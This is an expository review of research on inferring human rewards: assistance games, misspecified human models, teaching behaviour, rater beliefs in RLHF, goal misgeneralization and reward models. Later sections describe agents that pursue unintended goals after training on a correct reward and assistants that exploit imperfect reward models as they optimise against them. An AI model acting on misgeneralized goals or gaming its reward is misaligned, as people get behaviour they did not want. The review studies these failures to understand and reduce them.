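Suppose a person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). A person who acts as if alone starts with any useful ingredient, chosen at random, which means meat or bread for the sandwich and any of the three for the soup. If this person starts with bread, the robot can be only 60% sure that they want the sandwich. A person who is teaching the robot prepares tomatoes to ask for soup and does nothing to ask for a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but a robot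 that expects teaching can infer from it what to make.

With four recipes and three ingredients, Malik and colleagues recorded how often each pair made the right one:

| How the person behaves | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational non-teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, teaches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
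| Noisy, teaches | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational, doesn't teach | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy, doesn't teach | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

A robot that expects a rational teacher always succeeds with one. It succeeds only 74% of the time with a rational person who doesn't teach, and 36% of the time if that person is also noisy. Giving the robot the correct model of the noisy non-teacher raises its success rate from 36% to 48%, but giving it the correct model of the rational non-teacher lowers the rate from 74% to 70%. In theory, a robot that plans perfectly can't do worse with the correct model, so this drop is probably due to chance or to approximations in the planning.

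The person's behaviour mattered more than the robot's model of it. Even a robot that expected a rational non-teacher succeeded every time with a rational teacher. The robot that expected noisy non-teachers, the least helpful people, succeeded only 75% of the time with anyone who taught. In a population of rational teachers and noisy non-teachers, at least about two thirds would have to be noisy non-teachers for this robot to do better than one that expected rational teachers.

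Malik and colleagues also gave some simulated people a habit of waiting by awarding them 0.25 points each time they waited. This could confuse the robot, because waiting is one of the teaching signals. Person-robot pairs still did much better when the person taught. But Malik and colleagues programmed the teaching, so the results don't show how many real people would teach.

The kitchen problem was much larger than earlier CIRL problems. With two ingredients and three recipes, the older exact method took over six minutes, and the new one took about a tenth of a second. With more recipes, the older method ran out of memory. One of the solved versions had about ten billion states. Even so, Laidlaw and colleagues observe that earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible values of the reward parameter and used small grids and unrealistic goals, such as collecting gemstones. Their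 own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Although the new method made planning much faster, Lazarski and Fisac say that planning over a robot's possible beliefs is still too slow while the robot is working.

### Options the person never had

A robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done, one of the errors that Steinhardt and Evans listed. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use the term "choice set" for the options a person chooses from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, bigger one beside it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

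In four 20 × 20 grids with lava and a goal, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who picks the best route from one list and a robot that assumes the person chose from a different list. They left out cases in which the person chooses a route the robot considers impossible, because the robot could notice the mistake and fall back on safe behaviour. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake and measured the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real list, so negative regret means that the mistake helped.

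| Where the best route is | The robot's list, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Too short | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Too long | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Some routes missing, others added | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Too long | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some routes missing, others added | 2.06 |

When the person can choose the best route, mistakes about the other routes do little harm on average. The robot tends to be overconfident when its list of routes is too short and underconfident when it is too long. If the person would choose the same route from the robot's list as from the real one, swapping the two lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero if both versions are equally likely.

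The severe errors happen when the person's list is missing the best route and the robot's list is missing some of the person's options. For example, a person who can choose only between two long routes through lava takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the worse route and includes several short routes with little lava, the person seems to have picked the worst route available. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when the person dislikes both. In one trial the regret reached 24.7. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the high average comes from a few very bad cases.

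Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list when in doubt, because this makes the severe errors less likely. But a long list can still mislead. The robot that misread the peanut shopper had too long a list. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and the regret was 0.67. Apart from this example, they drew the lists at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the averages don't show how often real people's blind spots lead to the severe errors.

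### Treating biased people as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues studied eight ways people can depart from perfect rationality. The simulated people might choose somewhat randomly, plan only a few steps ahead, or overestimate how likely good outcomes are. Most tests used random decision problems with 10 states and 64 possible rewards. They measured how much probability the robot assigned to the true reward after watching the person.

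When the robot assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it often did very badly. In some cases it ended up giving the true reward a lower probability than it started with, so it would have done better to ignore the person. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid takes a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further away. The robot infers that the large reward can't be worth much more to them than the small one.

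The main comparison used β = 10, which makes the robot treat most choices as deliberate. A lower β would have limited the damage but slowed the robot's learning from people who really are noisily rational.

A roughly correct model of a person's bias often helped a lot. When the robot knew the type of bias but not its strength, it did much better in many cases than with the noisily rational model. It also did better when it knew that a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

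When the robot had the correct model of the person, seven of the eight departures from rationality made people easier to learn from, at least at some strengths. In one driving simulation, a car has to merge into traffic, and the driver has one of four possible rewards. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the robot learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and merges otherwise. After watching this driver, the robot typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for the driver who plans seven steps ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly, though that would help only if the robot knew exactly how they were doing it.

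### Learning the bias from data

Since nobody can list every human bias, a robot might try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give an example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A robot that attributes this to a weakness for short-term pleasures may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

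Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as a planner, which maps a person's reward to their actions. They used 8,000 simulated demonstrations in 14 × 14 grids, each specifying what the person would do in every square. In one method, the network learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and was then used to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. Another method used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate perfectly rational people, then adjusted both the network and the inferred rewards to fit the demonstrations.

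They tested 12 simulated people and measured how much of the maximum reward a robot would earn by using the inferred reward. The method with known rewards averaged 89.5%, and the one without them averaged 85 to 86%. Networks that assumed noisy rationality averaged 79.7%, and those that assumed perfect rationality averaged 67.0%. Learning the bias therefore helped, but the network was an imprecise planner. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed the person was close to optimal. These are some of the results:

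| Simulated person | Planner learned with known rewards | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Overconfident | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Noisy | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 79.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. This was true for all six simulated people who acted without noise. The exact planner did better even for the five with a bias, although it was wrong about them. The researchers suspect this is because most biased people still reach the best square eventually, and a robot can get nearly all the reward by going there and staying. When the people acted with noise, the learned planner did better in five cases out of six, often by a wide margin. Better neural planners might be precise and also learn the bias,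 but few real people could provide thousands of complete demonstrations or would have the same bias in every task.

The method without known rewards worked only because it started by assuming that people are nearly rational. When Shah and colleagues removed that assumption, the inferred rewards earned close to nothing. One version earned 2.6% no matter which of the 12 people it learned from, which suggests that its planner had learned to ignore the reward. If so, this is a practical case of the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, where the planner produces the right behaviour whatever the person wants.

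The version with almost useless rewards was also the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, its predictions were the most accurate for all 12 people. It predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, while the exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good. Shah and colleagues could see the problem because they had written the true rewards themselves. With real people, an experimenter who checked only the predictions would have chosen one of the two worst methods.

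## Experiments with real people

Experimenters can't program a real person's reward, so they assign participants a goal, for instance by paying them for each point or showing them a house to build. They can then check a robot's guess against that goal, while the participants still make their own mistakes. But because the experimenter supplies the goal, these studies reveal little about preferences that people have to work out for themselves.

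### Whether people teach

CIRL predicts that people will teach a robot if they know it is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) tested whether people do the same when another person is learning from them. In one experiment, 60 people recruited online crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned points, and each of three colours was either safe (worth 0) or dangerous (worth −2), so there were eight possible reward functions. The researchers told everyone which colours were safe. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group also received the points a second person would earn on a different grid after watching their route.

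The first group took efficient routes. People in the second group went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes people act as if alone, learned the rewards better from the second group.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) used these demonstrations to ask what a robot should assume when it can't tell whether a person is teaching. Suppose the man is equally likely to dislike grass or not to mind it, and his two routes are otherwise equally good. If he doesn't mind grass, he takes each route half the time when he acts as if alone, but always crosses the lawn when he is teaching. When he takes the path, a robot that assumes he acts as if alone becomes 67% sure that he dislikes grass, while a robot that expects teaching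 becomes certain. The first robot is therefore less sure than it should be if he is teaching, and the second can become certain of something false if he isn't.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where a person and a robot share a reward, the second mismatch scores no higher than the first. The proof starts with a teacher and a robot that expects teaching, then changes one of them at a time. Replacing the robot with one that assumes people act as if alone can't raise the score, because the original robot was the best match for a teacher. Replacing the teacher with someone who does act as if alone can't raise it either, because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with this robot as that person does. Bringing back the robot that expects teaching still can't raise the score, because the robot it replaces was the best match for this person. The results for noisy people in the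 cooking simulation fit this order.

The theorem isn't enough to decide which robot to build, because a robot that expects teaching still does best in theory with a person who is truly teaching. Milli and Dragan tested this robot and one that assumes people act as if alone, having each guess which of the eight rewards a real participant had. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expects teaching did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the other robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the robot that assumes people act as if alone also did slightly better than the first robot with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

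The likely reason is that people don't teach the way the model describes. In the model, a teacher gets a bonus for each step in proportion to how much it raises the robot's probability for the true reward. This model fit better than the model of someone acting alone for only 70.0% of the people who were supposed to be teaching. The model of someone acting alone fit better for 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model only 70% of the time, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, and the other robot's hardly changed. That can't be the whole explanation, since 90% would still have been the better score. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

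A mixture of the two models, which chose each action from one or the other with equal probability, predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it was no more accurate. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better than another for predicting behaviour but worse for inferring the reward behind it.

For example, suppose the man dislikes grass and always whistles on his way home. One model predicts the whistling perfectly but considers both routes equally likely whatever he thinks of grass. Another correctly gives a probability of 0.73 that he takes the path, but only 0.5 that he whistles. When he walks along the path, whistling, the first model's probability for this is 0.5 and the second's is 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.37. The first model predicts his behavior better, even though the robot can't use it to learn how he feels about grass.

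Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects people to teach it still gives them more control, but their evidence is the block-building example, not a study with people.

Milli and Dragan's data come from one small grid, and the teachers thought they were helping a person. Unlike everyday users of a robot, the teachers also got no feedback on what the learner had understood. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, and suspect that simpler robots might be.

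### How far a small error can spread

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a human model has to be. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is 0 when the predicted and real probabilities match and grows as they differ. They measured the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its weights and the true ones.

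Their first result is discouraging. If actions can vary continuously, a robot's model of a person can be arbitrarily close to correct and still lead the robot to infer a reward whose error is more than half the largest possible. Suppose a robot sees someone set a thermostat to 20.37 degrees and infers that they like a warm room. This person might have an odd habit of choosing almost exactly 20.37 when they want the room cool. A model that leaves out the habit is nearly right overall, because the habit covers such a narrow part of the dial, but it is badly wrong about the one setting the robot saw.

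Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the habit has to coincide with the data. They also prove a more hopeful result under a condition called strong log-concavity, which has to hold for both the person and the model. Roughly, if raising a reward weight has started to make an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Then

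expected error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

where c depends on how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves as the weights change. With c = 1, an average model error of 0.05 means an expected reward error of at most 0.1, and halving the first halves the limit on the second. The condition sounds mild, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks it.

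This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding that even a mild error in the discount factor can make a learned reward very wrong. The two results are compatible because the limit can be too high to be useful. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the model's is γ̃, Hong and colleagues show that the average model error is at most

2·|A|·R·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. With four actions, R = 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this comes to 640. For comparison, a model that simply considered all four actions equally likely would have an error of at most 1.4.

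The guarantee also assumes that only one reward fits the evidence, so it does not cover partial identifiability. It bounds the error in the weights but not the harm a robot might do with them. Hong and colleagues explain that the harm cannot be bounded without knowing something about the test environment, because some environments magnify small errors.

Ten people from the researchers' own research community played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The robot had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they were good pilots could mistake where they crashed for where they were aiming.

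Hong and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the ten players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then gave the robot a series of human models, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitator itself. As the model approached the imitator, the robot guessed the pad's position more accurately, and no small error in the model led to a very bad guess. This is encouraging, but every model in the series was a blend of the near-perfect pilot and the imitator, so each step towards the imitator improved the model in every respect. Researchers who don't know the true behaviour may correct one error and leave another that matters more, as seems to have happened with Milli and Dragan's mixture.

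### What demonstrations leave out

People may also show some preferences more clearly than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to think about it.

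Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own β, which stands for how much attention the person pays to it:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

Behaviour depends only on the product of β, the person's attention to a feature, and w, the strength of their preference about it, so a strong preference with little attention looks the same as a weak preference with full attention. The robot identifies features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations with those in mind. In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative corrections after this explanation than without guidance or after watching the robot perform the task.

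The robot can ask only about features on its list, and a list of possible goals can have gaps too. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people shared control of a robot arm with software that tried to infer what they were doing. A new method identified people's goals more accurately than CASPER, an earlier method with a fixed library of skills. When people pursued goals outside that library, CASPER spent longer trying to infer them but couldn't add them.

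### Writing one reward at a time

Ratner and colleagues tested whether people do better by writing a separate proxy reward for each environment than by adjusting a single reward until it works in all of them. Thirty people tried both methods on a grid with several kinds of terrain, and another 60 tried both on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants set the reward weights with sliders, aiming to reproduce a route the researchers showed them.

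Across the two tasks, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants hadn't seen. People also found it much easier. On the grid, their average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

Some of this advantage could have come from the robot treating the separate proxies as evidence but taking the single reward literally. So Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single reward. On the grid, this reduced regret, though separate rewards still did better. The comparison also tested IRD on proxies written by real people, which the Lavaland experiments had not done.

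Follow-up studies on the grid, with 80 people in each, found smaller average reductions of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. Designing a separate reward for each environment helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the problem was easy either way, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a single reward for all the environments. The time saved was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

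In a follow-up that illustrates partial identifiability, Ratner and colleagues estimated how many different rewards would produce the target route in each environment. Where many would, people finished designing their separate rewards sooner, but the robot had more regret later, because producing the target route ruled out few of the possible rewards. A designer who prefers training environments where it is quick to get the robot to behave correctly may therefore be choosing those that provide the least information about the intended reward.

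The participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, because the researchers gave them the route. They also couldn't have overlooked a terrain like lava, because the new grids only rearranged the familiar terrains.

### What raters believe about the agent

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters' judgements depend on both the behaviour they see and how capable they think the agent is.

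In the main example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater sees the car drive safely on both. Suppose arriving by the short road is worth 10 points, arriving by the long road is worth 6, and going over the cliff is worth −100. The short road is better if the chance of going over is below about 3.6%. A rater who puts the chance at 2% values the short road at 7.8 points and prefers it. If the car actually goes over 5% of the time after training, the short road is worth only 4.5 points, and the rater has taught the car to take the worse road. A rater who underestimates the car teaches it to take needless detours.

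Dandekar and colleagues conclude that raters should have in mind the best agent that training on their ratings could produce. That agent may be far from perfect, and its ability is hard to know in advance. They also simulated raters with different beliefs about how often an agent would move at random near a cliff. Accurate beliefs usually led to the best results, but when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 3.11 with raters who thought it never did and 1.47 with raters who knew the correct rate.

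In an experiment to test whether beliefs affect real ratings, 259 people compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. Each pair showed one faster drive and one more cautious drive, both legal.

After attention checks and random removals to make the groups equal, 138 people remained, 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would give more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand.

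Dandekar and colleagues excluded more than 40% of the participants and counted only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect may be different among ordinary raters. Participants' written comments suggest that the crash lowered their opinion of the car, though it might instead have made them more cautious about driving in general. The researchers didn't train a car on the ratings, so they can't say how much difference the effect would make on the road.

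If raters do behave like this, a system that learns from their comparisons could interpret their doubts about a clumsy car as a dislike of fast driving. The learned reward might then keep a much better car driving slowly. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or collecting ratings during training and regularly showing raters how the agent currently behaves.

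### An assistant trained on a model of real players

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance game with people on a much larger problem. In their version of the building game *Minecraft*, a player builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. The assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict both the finished house and the player's next actions, then searches through possible moves using those predictions.

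To train it, they needed a simulated player that behaved like a real one. They recorded five people playing 18 games, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as a helper, and compared eight human models. These are the results for four of them:

| Human model | Error in predicting people playing alone | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
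| Plans for the highest reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models built much faster than people and were poor at predicting what people would do. The imitator predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors added up. The fourth model searches for actions that earn a high reward, but favours those to which the imitator assigns a high probability. It came close to people on both measures.

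Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. Assistants trained with models that combine imitation and planning worked best overall. Those trained with the two models in the top rows of the table worked worst, so the standard assumption of noisy rationality did badly here. The researchers used the fourth model for their remaining experiments. With that simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179.

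Sixteen people each built a house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers, in varying order. The players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An expert human helper scored 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate human helpers scored 1.7. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the other wrong ones.

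This is good evidence that a human model built from a few hours of play can be accurate enough to train an assistant that helps new people. It doesn't show how much the choice of model matters to them, because the players never tried an assistant trained with a worse one. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak comparison, because it learned from only nine recorded games of human help, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full RLHF. The houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. The game showed players the plan as transparent blocks, so they always knew exactly what they wanted.

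Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending assistance games to chat assistants by having a language model play the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this, and gives the assistant a different model of the user from the one that produces the user's replies, so that the assistant has to work with an imperfect model of the user. But both the user and the assistant's model of the user are still simulated. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) recruited people to play the user in a shopping task to check whether its simulated shopper behaved like a real one.

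## Learned rewards tested in new settings on robots and language models

Most of the new environments in experiments so far rearranged things the robot had already seen. Lavaland added something new, but only a simulated terrain that was always harmful. Robots in homes will keep encountering objects that nobody used in a demonstration, and language models get requests unlike any that people have rated.

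### Laptops, liquids and modelling clay

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail when the objects change. In the first, a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee while keeping the cup away from a laptop. The person wants to keep liquids away from electronics, but the robot may learn to avoid laptops. It would then steer scissors around the laptop unnecessarily and carry a full cup over a phone.

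In the second, a person packs a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot correctly learns to pack it. The next time, there is modelling clay on the table. The robot has never fitted its reward to clay, so it could assign the clay any value.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws the same distinction for machine learning in general. An input can be out of distribution because features that used to occur together no longer do, as with the flooded path, or because an important feature appears for the first time, as with lava.

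GIFT tries to fix both failures without changing the learned reward. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the person's demonstrations with reference movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest route. It receives both as lists of measurements, with a description of what each one means, and writes a short statement of what the person was trying to do. In a new scene, it then decides whether each object plays the same role, given that intent, as an object from training. If so, the robot treats the new object as the familiar one, and if not, as a distractor. The reward for a new course of action ξ′ is

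R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

where R is the learned reward and f swaps new objects for familiar ones. If the intent is "pack art supplies", the clay counts as a paintbrush, and the robot packs it.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on a simulated arm with four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The tests used more than 50 objects that the robot had not seen in training. The robot predicted which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method on the backpack and drawer tasks, and 7% better on the other two.

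The methods compared with GIFT matched objects by their appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without telling it the intent. The first two could mistake a toothbrush or a broomstick for a paintbrush, and treat a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring. GIFT also beat the third, so its advantage doesn't come only from the language model's general knowledge.

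The simulated demonstrations came from a known reward function, so Amin and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with demonstrations recorded on a physical Franka arm. The robot scored several possible movements, each with a different unfamiliar object. With GIFT, it favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone, as the person wanted. Superficial similarities still misled the methods based on appearance and descriptions.

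GIFT replaces one assumption about human values with another, that the language model has correctly inferred the person's intent. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be gathering art supplies, which include clay, or painting supplies, which don't. GIFT settles on one interpretation, whereas an IRD robot would keep both. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT doesn't yet hold back when its interpretation is uncertain.

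They also prove a limit on the error that swapping objects can cause, but the limit depends on how similar the language model judges the objects to be. In the experiments, the model answered only yes or no, so every match counted as perfect and the limit was zero. The proof therefore assumes the matches are right.

The language model might also mislabel objects that matter for reasons unrelated to the task. A lit candle on the table has nothing to do with packing art supplies, so the model might label it a distractor. The robot would then ignore the candle, as Alice's first robot ignored lava.

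### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

Researchers often judge a learned reward by the behaviour of the agent that trained alongside it. A person compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, the system updates the reward to fit those comparisons, and the agent trains on the new reward. If the agent behaves well after many rounds, that suggests the reward is sound.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, checked this by freezing such rewards and using them to train new agents from scratch. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the first agent did better, but the new agents did worse.

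Their explanation is that a well-trained agent produces clips of mostly good running, so the reward contains little information about how to get from bad movement to good, which a new agent needs. The new agent is in the same simulated world as the first but starts in a part of it that the comparisons barely covered.

Their other main task was a grid with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner room. The first agent rarely went into the outer room, so the network that estimated the reward had little data about that room and gave some squares there high values by accident. With a single network, some new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many got almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the estimates of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

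Averaging several networks' estimates helps because their random errors partly cancel. Suppose the inner room is worth 1 point per step, and a network's estimates for 50 unseen squares are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At least one square will almost certainly look better than the inner room. If five networks make independent errors, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the chance that any square looks better than the inner room falls to about 47%. Averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share, such as one caused by a wrong model of the human.

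In these experiments, the comparisons came from a simulated person who followed the human model exactly, so the model was correct, but the rewards still failed. However, the tasks were simple, and training the first agent for longer did not have the same harmful effect in the grid as in HalfCheetah.

### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal after training on a correct reward, as the coin agent did. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure, called goal misgeneralization, from the effects of a wrong reward by looking at how the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. An agent that behaves badly scores poorly on that reward if it has misgeneralized, but highly if the reward was wrong.

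The coin agent learned both a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. But the actor still moved the agent through the wall all 114 times the agent got there. The researchers conclude that an actor might learn the wrong goal even if its critic has learned the right values.

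It is also hard to guess which wrong goal an agent will learn. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The reward function had been correct throughout training, but nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. In their study of goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue about arithmetic. Each sum had two unknown numbers, which the computer in the dialogue asked for before answering. When the researchers prompted Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it generated a question about what 6 was. The ten examples fit both a rule of asking only for unknown numbers and a rule of always asking at least one question.

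More recent work tries to predict an agent's goals from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents trained on one target and then on another. The researchers then tested the agents with 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that were not in training.

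The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the noisily rational formula to predict choices between pairs they had held back. For about 90% of those pairs, the formula correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent that preferred the yellow gem had favoured colour.

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, agents gave less weight to whatever was new about the second. Reversing the order of the targets could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Developers also train today's large AI systems in several stages. If the result carries over from these small mazes, the last stage's reward won't be enough to predict what a system will pursue.

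One remedy is to give rare situations more weight during training. If an agent that ignores the coin loses 10 points in one level out of every thousand, its average loss is only 0.01, so ordinary training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the largest loss instead, the same rule that Lazzati and Metelli apply to uncertain rewards. In experiments, this made goal misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it. The method requires at least one training level where the coin is not at the end.

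### Reward models as value learning at scale

The learned reward in RLHF comes from a reward model, a neural network that scores how good each response to a prompt is. In the usual training method, described in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which is better. The labels come from people, or increasingly from automated checks and other language models. The reward model then learns to predict the labels, on the assumption that the choices are noisily rational with β = 1. The main differences from the shopping robot are that the reward model learns from comparisons instead of walks and has billions of parameters instead of a few weights.

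Training an assistant in this way treats the reward model's score as the goal, which CIRL and IRD do not, so the assistant's failures don't show that CIRL or IRD would fail. But all three approaches assume that people's choices in some situations reveal what they would want in others, and reward models are the largest test of that assumption.

*RewardBench 2* tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unused requests from real users. A reward model has to pick the best of four responses. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the older RewardBench, which offered only two responses. Much of that drop could come from the extra responses, since a model that judges 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The top model averaged 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions,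 such as answering without the letter u.

Reward models do much worse when the user wants something unusual. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, used language models to write four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, and then wrote prompts that each suited only one response. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

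Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model that did best on pairs, chose correctly between two *RMGAP* responses 69.97% of the time. It scored 78.4% on *RewardBench 2*, where it mostly had to choose among four, so the format can't explain the lower score on *RMGAP*. Zhou and Li argue that developers usually test reward models as if everyone had the same preferences. A reward model that has learned what raters tend to like may miss what a particular user wants, even when the prompt states it. Some of *RMGAP*'s answers may be debatable, since language models wrote the prompts and the researchers inspected only 20% of the items by hand.

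Smaller changes reduce accuracy less. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a reward model that was 72.3% accurate on familiar material. Accuracy fell to 65.69% when the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and to 70.29% when they translated the prompts into other languages.

### Optimising against an imperfect reward

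These benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but an assistant's responses change during training. As the assistant learns to score highly, the reward model has to score responses less like the ones raters compared to train it. The assistant creates this new situation through its own behavior, as the tree-chopping agent does. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this mismatch as a basic weakness of collecting comparisons only once.

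Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty, so that the assistant maximises the average of

r(y) − λ·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

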